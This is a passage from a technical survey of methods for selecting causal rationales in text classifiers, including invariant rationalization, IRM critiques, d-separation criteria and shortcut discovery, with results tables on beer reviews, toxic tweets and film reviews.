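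They also chose the penalty weights and the number of training epochs using validation data in which the mark carried no information. A developer would have such data only if they already knew about the mark, in which case they could delete it instead.

Yu and colleagues' third player, the predictor that reads the unselected text, would do harm here because it could guess the label from the spurious mark if the selector left it out. The selector would therefore have to include the mark in the rationale. Chang and colleagues left the method out of the comparison for this reason.

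### Correlated beer scores

The beer experiment is more realistic because the spurious passages were already in the reviews. Chang and colleagues used linear regression to predict each aspect's score from the other aspects' scores, excluding the overall score. They used roughly the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors, where the aspects agree most, as one training environment and the next quarter as the other. They took 5,000 reviews from each, half positive and half negative. The 2,000 validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors.

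All methods selected a single window of fixed length. The table gives the F1 score against the sentences that people had marked.

| Aspect | Window | MMI | Third player | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Look | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Look | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Smell | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Smell | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Smell | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
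| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

The invariant method has the best score in eight of nine rows, and for smell with 10 tokens it nearly ties with the method that uses a third player. The differences are uneven and are largest for look. For palate, extending the window from 20 to 30 tokens lowered the invariant method's F1 from 48.00 to 33.87. Chang and colleagues report that trying several random initialisations helped them avoid poor solutions, so such results may depend on luck in training.

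Crowd workers saw only the rationale and had to guess which aspect it was about. At every rationale length, they were right most often when the invariant method had selected the rationale.

The invariant method's large improvement in rationales did not produce a matching improvement in accuracy. For the look aspect, with 20 tokens selected, validation accuracy was 77.70 percent with MMI, 82.56 with the third player and 81.30 with the invariant method. The third player's rationales had an F1 of only 14.47, against 53.48 for the invariant method. Relying on the wrong rationale should have lowered the third player's accuracy, because the aspects agree much less in the validation reviews than in the training reviews. Perhaps the aspects were still correlated enough for the wrong passage to predict the label, or the third player's selector encoded some of the label in its choice of tokens.

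### Toxic tweets

Classifiers for toxic language often treat mentions of minorities or the use of African American English as signs of toxicity. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to this problem, using 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. It uses RoBERTa for all three modules and divides the data in two ways. The lexical division has four environments: tweets with neutral identity terms such as "Muslim", tweets with offensive identity terms, tweets with other swear words, and the rest. The dialect division uses a topic model to sort tweets into African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English and other.

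The table gives the false positive rate, the percentage of non-toxic tweets that the classifier labelled toxic. "Word removal" is a simple alternative that deletes every word on the list of identity terms and swear words before training and testing.

| Non-toxic tweets with | Ordinary RoBERTa | Word removal | Invariant, lexical | Invariant, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral identity terms | 8.4 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
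| Offensive identity terms | 81.0 | 78.6 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Other swear words | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| African American English | 16.9 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The overall F1 score for detecting toxic tweets fell only from 91.7 to 91.0 with either division. On tweets with neutral identity terms it fell further, from 90.1 to about 86. The percentages for offensive identity terms are weak evidence, because they are consistent with a test set containing just 14 non-toxic tweets with such terms.

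For the invariant models, Chuang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest false positive rate on development data from among those with an F1 score close to the best. This selection rule may account for part of the reduction in false positive rate. All the tests used tweets from the same source as the training data, so they measure bias but not accuracy under distribution shift.

The lexical division has a deeper problem because the environment is computed from the words that the selector should avoid. If the selector keeps "Muslim", the rationale already reveals the environment, so the predictor that receives the environment gains no information from it and the penalty is zero. If the selector drops the word, that predictor can still use the correlation between such words and toxicity, and the penalty rises. In theory, the lexical division therefore rewards the selector for keeping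 the word. This may be why the dialect division did at least as well on all four rows, including the three that concern words.

Some of the rationales are odd. The selector often picked no words for tweets that are easy to recognise as harmless. Chuang and colleagues suggest that words in harmless tweets are unstable predictors, but an empty rationale can equally be a code for "non-toxic". In other tweets, the selector dropped offensive words that the annotators had taken as toxic. Training took about nine hours, compared with two for the ordinary classifier.

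### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

Invariant rationalization adapts invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for any kind of input. IRM does not select tokens. It looks for an internal representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Solving that problem exactly is too hard, so in practice developers minimise

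$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big],$$

where $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ now stands for the model's output scores, and $w$ is a number that multiplies them. The gradient measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if all scores were a little larger or smaller. Suppose a cue is right in 90 percent of one environment and 70 percent of the other. A classifier trained on both together gives the indicated label a probability of 0.8, which is too cautious for one environment and too confident for the other, so both gradients differ from zero. A cue with the same reliability everywhere has no such cost.

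*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM works. In its model, some features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the distribution of $d_e$ other features changes between environments. If the input is a linear function of all these features, IRM recovers the right classifier only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some combination of the unstable features has a constant relation to the label across the training environments. In beer reviews, for example, the closing line might be more reliable for one brand and the palate passage for another, so that a suitable combination of the two looks equally reliable for both. IRM selects this combination because it satisfies the invariance condition and lowers the loss.

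For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinary classifier on unfamiliar inputs. Its penalty is almost zero, but so is its accuracy when the unstable correlations reverse in the test data. They prove that such a classifier exists, but not how often training finds one. Rationale selection could fail in the same way, because a selector that reads the whole text could pick the right passage in familiar reviews and the wrong one elsewhere.

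*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical form of invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses a gradient penalty, can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. This criticism applies less directly to the method of Chang and colleagues, which compares two predictors instead of using the gradient. But Kamath and colleagues also found IRM extremely fragile to sampling error, and a method that must detect a gap of 0.0017 bits is probably sensitive to it too.

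The largest experimental challenge is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods on seven image collections, under equal conditions. No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. When the validation data came from the training environments, IRM averaged 66.0 percent and ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent.

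Most of those collections involve domain shift, such as from photographs to cartoons, and there is no particular reason to expect IRM to help there. The exception is Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts its label to a different degree in each environment. IRM scored 51.8 percent on it and ordinary training scored 52.0. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead used validation data from the test environment to choose the settings, IRM scored 70.2 and ordinary training 58.5. So IRM could find a better classifier, but they did not identify it when they used the ordinary validation data. They conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

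IRM has also given weak results on text with natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker, He and Belinkov found little benefit in 2021 when they used MultiNLI genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations, as environments for language inference. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known shortcut was. IRM also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of tests with naturally occurring shifts.

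### Nine tests with a reversed cue

The failures with natural genres could mean that IRM does not work on text, or that genres don't differ in the right respect. Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM in the nine settings described earlier, using environments that certainly differ in that respect. For two of the origins, the cue matched the label or another property of the text in 70 percent of examples in one environment and 90 percent in the other. For a common cause, the word that stood in for the hidden variable was wrong in 1 percent of examples in one environment and 10 percent in the other. The table gives percentage accuracy after the reversal, first for ordinary training and then for IRM. The number in brackets is the accuracy IRM lost on data like the training data.

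| Origin of the cue | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7 → 67.2 (−5.6) | 41.7 → 79.8 (−4.1) | 14.7 → 72.8 (−2.2) |
| Common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 (−3.6) | 24.4 → 69.9 (−11.7) | 62.2 → 69.1 (−2.2) |
| Biased sampling | 54.4 → 72.1 (−5.5) | 75.6 → 83.6 (−4.5) | 20.9 → 70.1 (−7.8) |

IRM improved accuracy on the reversed data in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lowered it by 2.2 to 11.7 points on unchanged data. These results are consistent with those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because each setting has roughly one unstable feature and two environments, which satisfies or nearly satisfies their condition. A real collection of reviews, however, may contain hundreds of unstable words and phrases.

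The experiments also don't test rationales, because they don't select tokens. A fully trained model would have more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the cue than a single layer on top of a frozen model.

In the same study's search over penalty weights, ordinary training had higher accuracy on the reversed data than IRM with any of the four weights for cues with a common cause. This held on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise. These figures are averages over several strengths of the cue, but they are hard to reconcile with the middle row of the table. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose a weight of 100 because it did best or nearly best on reversed data in 31 of 48 cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about choosing a weight this way, though the gains for label-generated cues are too large to be explained by tuning.

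Grunenwald and colleagues tested how different the environments must be by varying the difference in the cue's reliability between them while keeping the average fixed. With no difference, IRM had no variation to learn from and behaved like ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for it to start discarding the cue, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

IRM was also much less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data. Flipping a quarter of the training labels lowered its score on the reversed book reviews only from 67.6 to 67.2 percent, whereas it lowered the score of ordinary training by 35 points.

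### Biographies and actors' names

The biographies are a more realistic case because names, pronouns and many other words indicate gender. IRM raised average accuracy on the reversed data from 43.4 to 78.8 percent across ten pairs of professions. The gain was larger for the five most similar pairs (43.9 points) than for the five least similar (26.9 points). IRM reached only 47.1 percent for attorneys against paralegals, still slightly worse than guessing. For DJs against paralegals, the average gain of 6.6 points was only half its standard deviation across training runs.

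Actors' names were harder to rule out. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted names into 5 percent of the film reviews in training, Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matched the label every time in one environment and in 85 percent of cases in the other. They then tested each review with no inserted name, with the matching name and with the misleading one.

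| Training | No inserted name | Matching name | Misleading name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 | 73.9 |
| IRM, weight 100 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 | 70.4 |

The strong penalty made the classifier much less dependent on names, but its average accuracy was lower. With a weight of 10, average accuracy was 74.5, slightly above ordinary training, but most of the dependence on names remained.

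The averages also hide an overcorrection. With the strong penalty, negative reviews still lost 14.8 points when they contained Morgan Freeman's name. Positive reviews gained 5.1 points when they contained Adam Sandler's, so the classifier had started to treat his name as a sign of praise. The average loss over the two classes was 4.9 points, which makes the classifier look nearly indifferent to names. A developer who tunes an invariance penalty should therefore check each class separately.

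### Choosing environments

Training environments are useful when the relation between the real evidence and the label stays the same across them but the reliability of the spurious tokens changes. Chang and colleagues suggest dividing beer reviews by brand, since some brands look better and others feel better in the mouth. According to the calculation with two passages, brands that differ only in quality will expose a closing line selected alone but not one selected together with the smell passage. It is more promising to divide reviews by source or period where reviewers write differently. For example, if one website asks for a separate note on each aspect and another asks for a single paragraph, the reliability of the closing line is likely to differ between them.

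The right way to handle label proportions depends on whether the text influences the label or the label influences the text. In Chang and colleagues' model, the smell passage influences the score. Suppose a developer resamples the better-smelling brand so that half of its scores are positive. For the closing line, $P(Y{=}1 \mid X_2{=}1)$ then returns to 0.9, the same as for the other brand, but for the smell passage, $P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}1)$ falls to 0.867. The closing line now satisfies the constraint and the smell passage violates it, which is the reverse of what the developer wanted.

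If the label comes first, as when a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes, the advice is the opposite. Any change in the share of positive labels alters $P(Y \mid X_1)$ even though people describe good smells just as before, and Grunenwald and colleagues accordingly kept the class proportions equal. (So did Chang and colleagues in the beer experiment, where the environments differed in how strongly the aspects agreed.)

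A developer can detect some bad choices of environments before invariant training. For each token that an ordinary selector picks often, the developer can compare the share of examples containing it that have positive labels across environments. If a suspicious token has the same share in every environment, the penalty cannot remove it. The developer can also train the environment-agnostic and environment-aware predictors on an ordinary selector's rationales and compare their losses on held-out data. If the losses are the same, the environments do not distinguish stable from unstable evidence in these rationales, and invariant training will probably give the same result as MMI.

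The opposite mistake is to divide the data so that the real evidence changes its meaning between environments, for instance because one group of annotators was stricter. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM systematically fails when the environments alter the causal relation itself, since no stable predictor then exists. The sign of this mistake is a gap that remains even when the predictors receive only the tokens that people marked. Raising $\lambda$ then drives the selector away from the right passage. Accuracy falls in every environment, and the rationales shrink or fill with neutral words.

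A developer with three or more environments can hold one out of training and use it to choose $\lambda$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this worked worse on average than ordinary validation, mainly because of Colored MNIST, where the held-out environment can be very unlike the test environment. With only two environments, holding one out leaves a single environment for training, and the method needs at least two to compare. The developer must then choose $\lambda$ on data from the training environments, where a classifier that uses the spurious token will usually score higher than one that doesn't.

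## Selecting causal tokens from a single dataset

Many datasets come from one source and have no useful division into environments. In the earlier example with binary variables, swapping the names of the smell passage ($X_1$) and the closing line ($X_2$) would leave every probability in the training data the same, so any criterion that uses only those probabilities must score the two equally.

A method that works on a single dataset therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. The most common assumption is that someone read each finished text and then labelled it, so the text influenced the label and not the other way round.

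### D-separation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, apply this assumption to beer reviews. In their diagram, a good brand tends to make beer that both tastes and smells good, and an annotator bases the smell score on the smell passage alone:

$$\text{taste passage} \leftarrow \text{brand} \rightarrow \text{smell passage} \rightarrow \text{smell score}.$$

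When each arrow in the causal graph is 90 percent reliable, the taste passage agrees with the smell score in 75.6 percent of reviews, even though it does not influence the score.

D-separation is a rule for working out from such a diagram which variables are independent once we know certain others. Two variables are d-separated, and therefore independent given what we know, if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the middle variable blocks a chain ($a \rightarrow b \rightarrow c$) or a fork ($a \leftarrow b \rightarrow c$). A collider ($a \rightarrow b \leftarrow c$) is blocked unless we know $b$ or something that $b$ influences.

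The only path from the taste passage to the score is a chain with the smell passage in the middle. Once we know the smell passage, also knowing the taste passage doesn't help us predict the score. But the smell passage still helps when we already know the taste passage, because an arrow connects the smell passage directly to the score.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the label has no causal effect on any part of the text, the rationale d-separates the unselected text from the label exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label. The rationale may also contain other text, which the length penalty has to remove.

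### Minimum conditional dependence

The theorem suggests a training criterion, which Liu and colleagues call minimum conditional dependence. The selector should choose $Z$ so that the unselected text adds nothing about the label, which means that $P(Y \mid Z)$ equals $P(Y \mid X)$. They measure the difference with the KL divergence:

$$\min_{M}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\big)\big] + \Omega(M),$$

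where $\Omega(M)$ is the usual penalty for length and scatter. A single predictor estimates both probabilities. For each batch of reviews, training has two steps:

1. The selector picks a rationale. The predictor classifies the full text and the rationale separately, and learns from the cross-entropy loss on both.
2. The predictor's weights stay fixed. The selector learns to make the output for the rationale match the output for the full text.

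The selector's target is therefore the full-text prediction, and the selector never uses the label directly.

Liu and colleagues present the criterion as an alternative to MMI, but the two are closer than that suggests. With exact probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\big)\big] = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The selector cannot change $H(Y \mid X)$, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising $H(Y \mid Z)$, which is the MMI criterion. In the brand diagram, MMI would also choose the smell passage, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.80 for the taste passage. Any advantage over MMI must therefore come from easier training. Liu and colleagues say that correlated passages create many local optima where MMI training can get stuck, and that their method avoids many of these.

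### Maximum remaining discrepancy

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, look at the text left over after selection. Removing plain noise from a review does not change what the rest indicates about the label. In the brand diagram, removing the taste passage doesn't either, because the smell passage is still there. Only removing the smell passage makes a difference. They therefore train the selector to maximise

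$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big)\big],$$

where $X_{-Z}$ is the review without the rationale.

The new criterion is meant to solve a problem with penalties such as the one in invariant rationalization. A selector can lower its loss by moving from noise to the taste passage if the penalty is too weak, or from the taste passage to noise if it is too strong. The new criterion gives noise and the taste passage the same score, so the selector can improve only by moving towards the smell passage.

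Training follows the same two steps as before, except that the predictor receives the leftover text instead of the rationale, so it never learns to classify rationales. A developer who wants a rationale classifier must then train another predictor on the selected tokens. Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for such a predictor.

### Both criteria on two kinds of correlated passage

The table gives the value of each criterion in bits, first for the brand diagram and then for the example in which the score influences the closing line. Lower is better for conditional dependence, and higher is better for remaining discrepancy.

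| Selected | Taste: dependence | Taste: discrepancy | Closing line: dependence | Closing line: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passage | 0.53 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Smell passage only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correlated passage only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.74 |

Conditional dependence works as intended for the taste passage. It is zero when only the smell passage is selected, so adding the taste passage brings no further gain. Selecting the taste passage alone does not raise the remaining discrepancy, but adding it to the smell passage raises the discrepancy from 0.33 to 0.53. Once the smell passage is removed, a leftover taste passage would still help predict the label, so the selector gains by removing it too. The argument that spurious text counts as noise does not cover this case because it compares one kind of text at a time. Only the length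 penalty then keeps the taste passage out of the rationale.

Neither criterion excludes the closing line. Once the selector has picked a favourable smell passage, a favourable closing line still raises the probability of a good score from 0.9 to 0.988, so keeping it improves the result on both criteria. If the rationale has room for only one passage, the smell passage and the closing line tie on both criteria.

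The assumptions exclude cases where the label affects the text. The 2023 theorem requires that there be no such effect, and the 2024 diagram has no arrow from label to text. Liu and colleagues consider the requirement natural because annotators usually label texts that already exist. The exceptions they mention are images edited after labelling and time series in which earlier labels affect later data collection.

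However, there are exceptions in text too. Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses to fit a given label, and Chang and colleagues inserted punctuation according to the label. BeerAdvocate users gave the scores and wrote the reviews themselves, so no annotator read a finished text first. The proof also assumes that all direct causes of the label are in the text. A reviewer's opinion of the smell may shape the score, the smell passage and the closing line. The closing line can then remain informative about the score even though the score influences nothing.

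Part of the theorem still holds if the label does influence the text. A rationale that d-separates the rest of the text from the label must contain every direct cause of the label that appears in the text, but it may also have to contain effects of the label, such as the closing line.

### Tokens that are necessary and sufficient

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores each selected token by the probability that the label would be $y$ if the token were selected and would not be $y$ if it were left out, with the rest of the selection unchanged. This measure involves changing only the selection, whereas Joshi and colleagues' measures of necessity and sufficiency involve changing the words of the text.

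Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same review, so estimating this probability takes assumptions. The label must depend on the text only through the true rationale, and the text must contain everything relevant to both the selection and the label. If selecting the right token also never makes the correct label less likely, the probability equals a simple difference. Zhang and colleagues drop this last condition, because it may fail during training, and use the difference as a lower bound:

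$$c_j = \max\{0,\ q(y \mid Z) - q(y \mid Z \text{ without token } j)\}.$$

Suppose the rationale is "not wonderful" and the predictor gives the negative label a probability of 0.9. If removing "not" lowers this to 0.1, the word scores 0.8. If a rationale contains both "wonderful" and "lovely", removing either word might barely change the label's probability, so both would score near zero. The measure therefore discourages selecting redundant evidence as well as irrelevant tokens.

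Training adds the scores to the ordinary objective:

$$\min\ \mathrm{CE}\big(Y, q(Z)\big) + \lambda\, \delta(M) - \mu \cdot \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} \log(1 + c_j),$$

where $\delta(M)$ is a penalty on length and $R$ is a random sample of selected tokens, equal in number to 5 percent of the text's length. In each round, the selector picks a rationale, and the method makes one copy for each sampled token with that token removed. The predictor classifies the original and all the copies, and both modules then learn from the combined loss. The extra copies make the method expensive for long texts, and Zhang and colleagues left out beer reviews of more than 120 tokens.

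In the brand diagram, this score separates the two passages. Suppose the selector has picked both and both are favourable. Removing the taste passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so it scores zero, while removing the smell passage lowers the probability to 0.756, so it scores 0.144. If the selector has instead picked the smell passage and the closing line, removing either one lowers the probability from 0.988 to 0.9, so both score 0.088 and the method cannot distinguish them.

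Zhang and colleagues' simulation resembles the brand diagram. The label depended on two features, and a third was a noisy copy of one of them. The two features that the label depended on had the highest average score and gave the best accuracy, both on ordinary test data and after a change in how the features vary together. The simulation did not include a feature that the label influences.

*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) applies the idea to explanations that language models write when they judge whether a claim is true. It scores types of verification step, such as checking the source, instead of tokens.

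### Adjusting for a common cause

If we knew the brand of each beer, we could remove its influence directly. The standard formula for this is backdoor adjustment, which *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (2025) gives in general form. For the taste passage $T$ and the brand $U$ it is

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(T{=}1)) = \sum_{u} P(Y{=}1 \mid T{=}1, U{=}u)\,P(U{=}u).$$

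The notation $do(T{=}1)$ means setting the taste passage to favourable, whatever the brand. Among good brands, 82 percent of the smell scores are positive, compared with 18 percent among the others, whether or not the taste passage is favourable. Averaging over the two equally common groups gives 0.5 either way, so the taste passage has no effect on the score. Without adjustment, a favourable taste passage appeared to raise the probability of a positive score to 0.756. For a favourable smell passage, the probability is 0.9 both before and after adjustment.

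*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue et al., 2023) proposes Inter_RAT, which uses backdoor adjustment to select rationales. Liu and colleagues object that a dataset rarely records the common causes to adjust for, and that these are extremely hard to measure. Adjusting for the brand would also not remove a correlation that arises because the score influences the closing line.

### Agreement with human marks

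Most of the evidence for these methods comes from measuring how well the tokens they select overlap with the tokens people marked. The table gives F1 scores on the unfiltered beer reviews, where the aspects are strongly correlated, when the methods select about 10 percent of the text.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, earlier figures | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Basic model, retrained in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
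| Invariant rationalization | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Shared encoder | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| Minimum conditional dependence | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Maximum remaining discrepancy | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The second row affects how to read the others. In 2023, Liu and colleagues copied the basic model's figures from the Inter_RAT article, and minimum conditional dependence appeared to be 28 to 40 points ahead. In the 2024 comparison, the basic model did far better, and the lead shrank to 3.9 points for look and 0.7 for palate. The lead remained large for smell, where the basic model's results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 21.7 points). The figures for invariant rationalization and backdoor adjustment also come from the Inter_RAT article, so better tuning might raise them too.

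For the look aspect, the best F1 scores are already near the limit. People marked 18.5 percent of the text, so a selector that picks only 10 percent cannot get an F1 above about 70.

Maximum remaining discrepancy beat minimum conditional dependence in all 18 combinations of aspect and length, including the hotel reviews. The largest gain was 10.4 points, for palate with 10 percent selected, and the others ranged from 0.1 to 4.7. With 30 percent selected, the gain for palate fell to 0.1. This fits the calculation above, in which the criterion rewards adding correlated text once the rationale contains the real evidence, but results for that setting vary too much between runs to confirm it.

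In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, a different group (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested minimum conditional dependence and backdoor adjustment with BERT. They used ordinary test data from five datasets in the ERASER benchmark, which covers film reviews, reading comprehension, medical trials and fact-checking. Minimum conditional dependence improved on the basic model's rationale F1 on all five, by 1.0 point on film reviews and 19.2 on fact-checking. It also raised classification scores by 0.9 to 13.1 points. Backdoor adjustment gave broadly similar results.

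Better rationales did not reliably improve accuracy on beer reviews. When the models selected 10 percent of tokens, minimum conditional dependence had a rationale F1 13.7 points higher than the shared encoder for smell and 10.8 points higher for palate. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 87.5 percent against 87.7 percent for smell and 87.3 percent against 87.9 percent for palate.

Results with pretrained models vary even more. On the filtered reviews for look, minimum conditional dependence had an F1 of 87.1 with BERT, compared with 29.8 for the shared encoder and 14.7 for the basic model. But Liu and colleagues warn that such results are very sensitive to tuning and recommend small models for comparing methods.

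In a later paper, *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues train the selector to maximise the length of the vector that the encoder produces for the rationale, instead of comparing label probabilities. The idea is that a network produces longer vectors for inputs it has learned to use. They report better rationales than MMI and several of its variants on four text datasets. But a network that has learned to use the closing line should produce a longer vector for that too, so the criterion doesn't evidently protect against spurious tokens.

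### Accuracy when planted punctuation disappears

Liu and colleagues do not test accuracy under distribution shift in either of their articles on the two dependence criteria. Zhang and colleagues do, using a version of Chang and colleagues' punctuation experiment. They inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of each beer review in the training and validation data, so that the mark matched the label in 80 percent of cases, and left the test reviews unchanged. The cue is therefore absent at test time, which is a milder change than reversing its correlation with the label.

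The experiments used only smell and palate, since the first sentence of a review is usually about look. There were 14,085 training reviews for smell and 9,592 for palate, with 200 test reviews for each. All methods used BERT, had no penalty for selecting scattered tokens, and were trained five times. At test time, they selected 10 percent of the tokens.

The table compares six methods. The information bottleneck method is Zhang and colleagues' method without the necessity-and-sufficiency term. A2R adds a second predictor that receives a soft version of the selection. The first accuracy number is from a separate experiment without inserted marks in training, and the second is from training with them. The F1 scores are also from training with marks. The "marks" column gives the percentage of inserted marks in the validation data that the selector picked.

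| Method | Smell: accuracy | F1 | Marks | Palate: accuracy | F1 | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 82.4 → 79.0 | 18.4 | 97.4 | 74.0 → 72.0 | 18.6 | 55.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 83.5 → 80.2 | 20.1 | 97.6 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| A2R | 82.5 → 82.0 | 26.8 | 60.7 | 74.3 → 73.5 | 22.0 | 39.7 |
| Shared encoder | 86.0 → 84.5 | 27.0 | 41.2 | 77.0 → 76.2 | 21.7 | 11.6 |
| Invariant rationalization | 84.3 → 84.0 | 27.9 | 40.3 | 76.8 → 76.5 | 22.5 | 7.2 |
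| Necessity and sufficiency | 86.6 → 85.0 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 75.7 → 73.0 | 23.8 | 3.0 |

Zhang and colleagues' method selected the mark least often and had the highest F1 for both aspects. For smell it also had the highest accuracy, half a point above the shared encoder. For palate, four of the five other methods were more accurate. The information bottleneck method selected the mark nearly eight times as often for palate, yet its accuracy was 2.2 points higher.

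These differences in accuracy are small for a test set of 200 reviews, where the standard error of a single run is about 2.5 to 3 points. The clearest result is on smell, where adding the new term to the information bottleneck method raised accuracy by 4.8 points, nearly doubled F1 and reduced the share of marks selected from 97.6 to 37.9 percent.

The comparison with invariant rationalization is less informative, because the mark predicted the label equally well throughout the training data. Zhang and colleagues built the environments from estimated scores for the other aspects, so the mark's relationship to the label varied little between environments, and the invariance penalty did little to discourage selecting it.

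The inserted mark is also a cue generated by the label, and in theory none of the criteria can rule out such cues. If the real evidence gives a positive label a probability of 0.9, a matching mark raises it to about 0.97. The mark therefore gets a small positive score under the necessity-and-sufficiency measure, which slightly favours keeping it during training. This may partly explain why the selector still picked more than a third of the marks for smell.

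In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues retrained the shared encoder with a lower learning rate. Its F1 for smell rose from 27.0 to 42.7, above their method's 37.8, but its accuracy on the same test reviews fell from 84.5 to 65.3 percent. For palate, halving the number of training epochs raised F1 from 21.7 to 32.6, with accuracy at 76.3 percent, and both figures were better than their method's. Changing one training setting therefore affected F1 about as much as changing the method, and the setting with the best rationales for smell had the worst accuracy.

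### Discovered shortcuts as negative examples

Yue and colleagues identify spurious tokens using rationales that people have marked in part of the training data, 25 percent in their experiments. They assume that an ordinary selector, trained without these marks, will pick a mixture of real evidence and shortcuts, so they treat anything it picks that people did not mark as a potential shortcut. In one negative film review, the ordinary selector picked "received a lukewarm response". The annotators had not marked this phrase, which describes other people's opinions.

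The developer first trains an ordinary selector and predictor. They run both on the marked texts and collect as shortcuts all sequences of three or more consecutive selected tokens that people did not mark. A new model then learns from the labels and the human marks, with an extra loss that trains its predictor to give all labels equal probability when it receives only a shortcut. The same model also trains on the unmarked texts in the usual way, with shared weights to carry over what it learned about shortcuts.

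In a second version, another network learns to reproduce a shortcut's internal representation from the full text, so the method can apply a similar loss to texts without marks. Either version can also create extra training texts by replacing the discovered shortcuts with words of similar meaning.

The definition works poorly if annotators mark only enough text to support the label. The method will then treat any further evidence that the selector finds as a shortcut, and the predictor will learn to ignore it.

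Yue and colleagues measured performance on new data by training on one collection of film reviews and testing on two others, IMDB and SST-2. IMDB is similar to the training data, while SST-2 contains short extracts from professional reviews. They report F1 for the predicted labels, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size.

| Training | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.3 | 45.3 |
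| Labels and 25% human marks | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| The same, with shortcut loss | 90.3 | 79.4 |
| The same, with imitated shortcuts | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| Imitated shortcuts and word replacement | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The shortcut methods improve on human marks alone by less than a point on IMDB and by 3.5 to 4.0 points on SST-2. On SST-2, word replacement adds another 3.6 points to the version with imitated shortcuts. Human marks account for 30.6 points, most of the improvement over training on labels alone.

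The score of 45.3 for training on labels alone may have little to do with shortcuts. The selector had learned to pick about 10 percent of the words in long reviews, and 10 percent of a 20-word extract is two words. Yue and colleagues did not test whether the discovered shortcuts were less predictive in SST-2 than in the training data, or include a full-text classifier trained on labels alone. The experiment therefore shows better accuracy under a domain shift, but not how much of the gain came from avoiding spurious tokens.

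## Changing the training data so that only the rationale predicts the label

The methods for a single dataset couldn't distinguish the smell passage from the closing line, because both predict the score equally well in the training reviews. A developer can instead add edited reviews to the training data, which weakens the link between the closing line and the score. Ravuru and Srivastava also edited texts, but they used them to test a finished classifier.

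### Two kinds of edit

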